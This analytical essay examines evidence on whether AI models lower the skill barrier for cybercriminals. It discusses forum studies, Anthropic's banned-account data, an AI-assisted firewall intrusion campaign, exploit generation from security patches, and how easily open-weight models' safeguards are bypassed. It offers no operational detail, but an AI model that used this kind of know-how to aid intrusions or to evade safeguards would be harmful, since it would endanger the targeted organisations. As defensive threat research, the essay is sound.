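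The posts up to the end of 2025 mostly support the researchers. People who could already program said coding assistants saved them time, mainly on ordinary software tasks. Others warned that a user who doesn't understand code won't know which part has broken or how to ask for a fix. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of people using AI to discover new vulnerabilities, and little sign that beginners were using it to produce working criminal tools. Even skilled users seemed to benefit only modestly, because they had to spend some of the time they saved checking the code.

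Products sold as AI without safeguards attracted much interest but few reports of success. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Ways around the safeguards of mainstream models also became harder to find after 2024 and often stopped working within days. The researchers take this as evidence that safeguards help, though determined people can still get past them.

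AI had made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where people already depended on automation and earned little from each page or victim. This gives some support to the claim that criminals use AI for more than writing malware. But the researchers found almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of cybercrime, and no market for such services. They had coined the term "Stand-Alone Complex" for a future in which one person could buy a criminal gang's work as a largely automated package. A market in frameworks like GTG-1002's would be a step towards that future, but they saw none on the forums.

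*AI in the underground*, a study of these markets by the security company Sophos, offers some support. Sellers were offering access to AI models, but Sophos saw a "knowledge gap", with people asking one another for help with things as basic as setting up the tools.

### The first half of 2026

Coding agents improved quickly around the end of 2025, so a study ending then would soon have been out of date. Hughes and colleagues took a new sample of 175,290 threads from November 2022 to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads to see what had changed.

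The biggest change was that, from January, people on the forums began using Claude for vibe coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers were doing. They used it overwhelmingly for the general software that an illegal business needs, rather than for code specific to cybercrime. They also discussed agents in some threads, but mostly for dull administrative work, maintenance and running bots. The University of Edinburgh's headline for the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, therefore no longer fits the researchers' results.

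The researchers still concluded that only people who were already skilled were using vibe coding effectively. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and more people complained about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain. Users were still looking for ways around safeguards, but their methods had become more elaborate, apparently because AI companies were blocking the simpler ones.

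A market had also developed around AI. People advertised and requested AI skills, sold services such as removing watermarks from AI-generated images, and cheated one another with fake access to Claude. Prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. The researchers describe AI-assisted coding as a new baseline rather than a "gold rush". In one thread they consider typical, people supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

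Many posters announced that they had finished software with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This partly supports Klein's argument, since some of them may have been unable to finish the software without AI. But their complaints are also what one would expect if programming was never the main obstacle. More people can make a product, but they still have to find customers, and they now have more competitors.

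The researchers also suggest that AI could increase cybercrime by putting programmers out of work, since some of them may turn to crime. The number of capable offenders would then rise without any beginner becoming more skilled, so even a clear increase in competent attacks wouldn't by itself show that AI makes novices more capable.

### How far the forum evidence reaches

The 2026 results are based on reading much less material than the earlier ones. They are also newer than the peer-reviewed work. The University of Edinburgh said the researchers would present the reviewed findings at a workshop in June 2026, but the new sample runs into July. The 2026 results are more relevant to current tools than anything in the 2025 sample, but I would put less weight on their details.

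 Readers should treat them as a good early indication.

Forum posts are also imperfect evidence of what people do, because people exaggerate, keep profitable methods to themselves and misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that successful users may stay silent, but argue that real gains would normally lead to guides, services and tools for sale. They saw this happen where AI was useful, such as in spam websites, so their argument is fairly persuasive for anything a criminal could profitably sell.

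It is less persuasive when the seller has no reason to mention AI. The researchers found threads by searching for words such as "Claude" and "GPT", so they would have missed an advertisement for AI-written ransomware if neither the seller nor anyone replying mentioned AI. They could therefore have missed the British seller in Anthropic's August 2025 report, even though that seller advertised on criminal forums.

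The study also covers only forums that anyone can join. It excludes invitation-only groups, organised crime and state hackers, so its results are compatible with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. But they conflict with Klein's claim, repeated in his SANS Institute abstract, that AI lowers the skill attackers need. Klein and the forum researchers could still both be right about the people they observed. Klein's team studies accounts it caught misusing Claude, while the forum researchers study people who chose to post in public, and someone who can run an extortion campaign alone with Claude Code has no obvious need to post there.

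## What the evidence of 2026 shows about who gains

Through 2025, the evidence for Klein's argument consisted of about a dozen operations that his team had selected. Amazon published its own investigation in February 2026. In June, Klein, Guru and Moix published a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Klein's team published its most detailed set of cases in September.

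### Whether unskilled attackers gain

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. "Threat", worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's bad intentions are, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection. "Vulnerability", also worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how easily the user could automate it, so using Claude Code adds more points than using the chat window. "Impact", worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential damage.

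Security teams often multiply such factors, so that a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them together instead, so that someone who had built working malware would score highly even with no known victim yet. They acknowledge that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It is also only a rough guide to uplift, since up to 35 points are for the person's intent, skill and caution, much of which they would have had without Claude.

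In the result that bears most directly on skill, the researchers found a correlation of 0.28 between the skill grade and the rest of the score. Squaring that shows that differences in skill account for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. This is what one would expect if, because of AI, a person's own ability no longer mattered much to how dangerous they were.

The correlation of 0.28 could have other explanations. Claude's skill grades are bound to contain errors, and random errors pull a correlation towards zero. The selection of accounts could do the same. If Anthropic notices beginners mainly when they do something alarming, the sample leaves out harmless beginners, and the rest look about as dangerous as the experts. There is also no equivalent figure for attackers before AI, so we can't tell whether the correlation has fallen.

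A similar problem affects a comparison in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that skill now matters little. But the counts include only techniques for which the actors used AI, and experts need AI's help with fewer techniques.

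In the study, the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. They also write that the number of actors is growing, but their figures are shares. Suppose that 134 of 400 actors scored medium or higher in the first period, or 33.5 percent. If the second period had the same 134 but only 105 low-risk actors, the share would rise to 56.1 percent with no increase in the number scoring medium or higher.

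Nearly all the actors rated "medium or higher" were rated medium. Anthropic gave the telecommunications company Verizon data on 793 actors from almost the same period, and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) shows that fewer than 1 percent of them were rated high or critical. The rise was therefore mostly from low to medium.

Guru and colleagues say they saw more "low- and mid-skill actors" using models in live operations, not just to prepare for them. We would expect this if the skill claim is right, but Guru and colleagues don't say how many they saw.

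The Amazon case is better evidence because the investigators could see the attacker fail. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker had left attack plans, code and working notes on a server that anyone could reach. The notes recorded repeated failures. The attacker couldn't repair an attack that didn't work, and struggled whenever a network differed from the AI's plan.

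Despite this, the attacker took over the central account systems of several organisations and copied their complete databases of credentials. AWS rates the attacker's own ability as "low-to-medium" and concludes that such an operation would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team. That supports both the skill claim and the labour claim, although the attacker wasn't a complete beginner and could already run standard hacking tools.

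Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells AI services itself, so it isn't disinterested. But its conclusions come from the attacker's own files, so they are a useful check on what Klein's team infers from conversations with Claude.

Klein's team goes further in its September report and claims that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The best candidate for an unsophisticated attacker among its cases is a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), labelled GTG-50029. In spring 2026 this person pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. They stole about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a dark-web search service for looking up supporters of the movement they opposed.

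Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into something like a state hacking group, but it doesn't establish what this person could do before using AI. The person had a custom scanner for finding exposed access keys and a system of agents that checked one another's findings. A novice might have had Claude build all of it, but a professional programmer with a political grudge could have left the same traces. The case is very good evidence that one person can do a team's work, but it doesn't show how much skill that person needed.

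The report's main example of increased capability is a set of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says that operators often didn't understand the networks they were in and left the details to the AI, which is some evidence that AI reduces the skill attackers need. But Anthropic's case study also calls them "advanced threat actors", so they are a poor example of attacks that don't require sophisticated attackers.

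The third case, GTG-10007, is a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates studying computing and communications engineering, and one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. They probably lacked an experienced operator's judgement, and AI may have let them do work that would normally come years later in a career. That does lower the barrier, but for people who already had most of the skills they needed.

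None of these operators is clearly a beginner, but beginners could now skip what Klein called the hardest part of the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, building the framework. Anthropic reports that anyone can download frameworks with much of the same machinery, and that the hacktivist used one. Beginners still seem to face other obstacles, judging by the newcomers on criminal forums who couldn't get anything useful out of coding tools.

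### Which stages AI is used for

Together, the 832 accounts used AI for all 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, but very unevenly. Guru and colleagues found that 574 of them, or 69 percent, used it to develop capabilities, which mostly meant writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network. Four tactics that mostly come later in an attack (gaining higher privileges, lateral movement, extracting data and causing damage) made up less than 9 percent of the 13,873 actions in the study.

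So most of these people used AI to prepare, but we can't conclude that they did the rest by hand. Many probably never got into a network and so had no use for help with lateral movement. Others may have used a different company's model once they were in.

AI use shifted somewhat towards the later stages of attacks during the year. Requests for help finding accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9 percent, while requests for help with phishing fell 8.6 percent. The researchers regard this as a sign of growing danger, because the actors who used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all actors. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, since an actor already inside a victim's network will tend to get more points for impact.

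The every-stage claim also covers collecting the money, but the study contains little about that. ATT&CK ends with damage to the victim's systems and has no tactic for negotiating a ransom, selling stolen data or laundering the proceeds. The September cases provide some of the missing evidence. One ShinyHunters affiliate used Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the cardholders' addresses.

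Even so, Anthropic writes that humans were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. The fullest example of AI use at every stage is a Russian espionage group whose AI agents registered web addresses, sent phishing emails, sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and rebuilt malware that security products had detected. As with the Vietnam campaign in the 2025 report, the actor was a state group rather than a criminal one.

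Getting victims to pay may also remain a bottleneck. In Verizon's data for the year to October 2025, ransomware appeared in 48 percent of breaches, up from 44 percent, but 69 percent of victims refused to pay and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. A criminal who uses an agent to send twice as many demands won't double their income if a larger share of victims refuse.

### Depth or scale

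AI could help attackers reach more victims or break into better-defended ones. In the Amazon case, it mainly helped the attacker reach more victims, although the figure of 600 firewalls probably overstates AI's contribution. The attacker got in by trying commonly reused passwords on devices that were exposed to the internet and required only a password. Criminals had programs that did this long before language models existed. Some of the firewalls also belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer than 600 victims.

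AI probably made more difference after the break-in, when the attacker had to sort the stolen settings, write tools and plan a route through each network. Even there the gain was limited, as AWS found that the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated routes and moved on to easier targets when defences were stronger. Small organisations with weak passwords are at risk from such an attacker, who can easily try everyone and so has no need to choose. An organisation with up-to-date software and a second login step would probably have escaped this attacker.

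Verizon came to much the same view of the Claude accounts, under the heading "It's not depth of use—it's breadth of reach". Its analysts counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique that people had asked Claude to help with. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none, so attackers were overwhelmingly automating what others had done before. The test rates techniques by how rare they are, so an attacker who used a common technique on a very well-defended target would look unremarkable.

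In the September cases, the group with the two students ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the maker) in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several unknown flaws in one major product. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to break into at least four sites. Anthropic nevertheless writes that no operation depended on "some entirely novel technique". That can be true, because a newly discovered flaw may be of a familiar kind, but finding one is a good deal harder than guessing passwords.

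An experiment from October suggests that this kind of technical depth is getting cheap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows where the flaw is, so this is easier than finding one from nothing. The experimenters were also researchers who knew what to ask for. But the model did the technical work autonomously, and Amazon's attacker kept failing at this sort of work.

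The evidence for shallow gains is also older. Verizon's sample of accounts and Amazon's investigation both end in February 2026, before the large jump in AI's hacking ability in April. I expect a sample from late 2026 to show a larger gain in depth, at least among people with some training.

### How others took up the claim

Verizon also accepts the claim about skill, writing that AI lets less skilled attackers use well-known techniques they couldn't have managed before. Verizon's agreement isn't independent confirmation, since its data on AI use came from Anthropic and it thanks Guru and Klein as research partners.

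Verizon's own breach records are independent and less dramatic. Phishing made up 44 percent of the break-in methods that the banned actors sought AI's help with, but its share of actual breaches stayed at 16 percent. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced groups write better English without helping them fool more people. The share of breaches that began with attackers exploiting a software flaw did rise, from 20 to 31 percent. AI may be partly responsible, but the median organisation also had 16 critical flaws to patch, up from 11, and the median time to finish patching one rose from 32 days to 43.

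Verizon's 31 percent figure covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not anyone used AI. *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, instead attributes 31 percent of recent breaches to AI-assisted attacks.

The study of banned accounts had a similar reception. The trade publication Help Net Security covered it under the headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, although the study reports less about low-skill hackers than about any other group. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Amazon case in its AI incident monitor as a demonstration of "how AI lowers the barrier for large-scale cybercrime". An AI wrote that summary, and the entry, *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally*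 (2026), carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

Governments have mostly warned about speed instead. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That warning would be just as justified if all the gains went to experts.

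### How long one company's safeguards can hold

For someone banned from Claude, the most important alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

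The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap with an earlier model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models in most of 2025. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, though the simulation had no defenders. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

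The cases in the September report began in December 2025, and the attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, not its most capable ones. By the following summer, someone starting a similar campaign could have downloaded a model roughly as good as those available when the first cases began. The safeguards on Claude would therefore have given defenders extra months rather than years, although the attacker would still have needed suitable hardware or a hosting service.

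Open models also come with weaker safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests and never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, but AISI, which does not, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

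The companies behind mainstream models can keep closing the ways around their safeguards, but nobody can fix a copy of an open model that is already on someone else's computer. One skilled person can therefore remove an open model's safeguards and pass the altered version on to people who couldn't have done it themselves. For beginners, this could matter more than the gap in ability between open and mainstream models.
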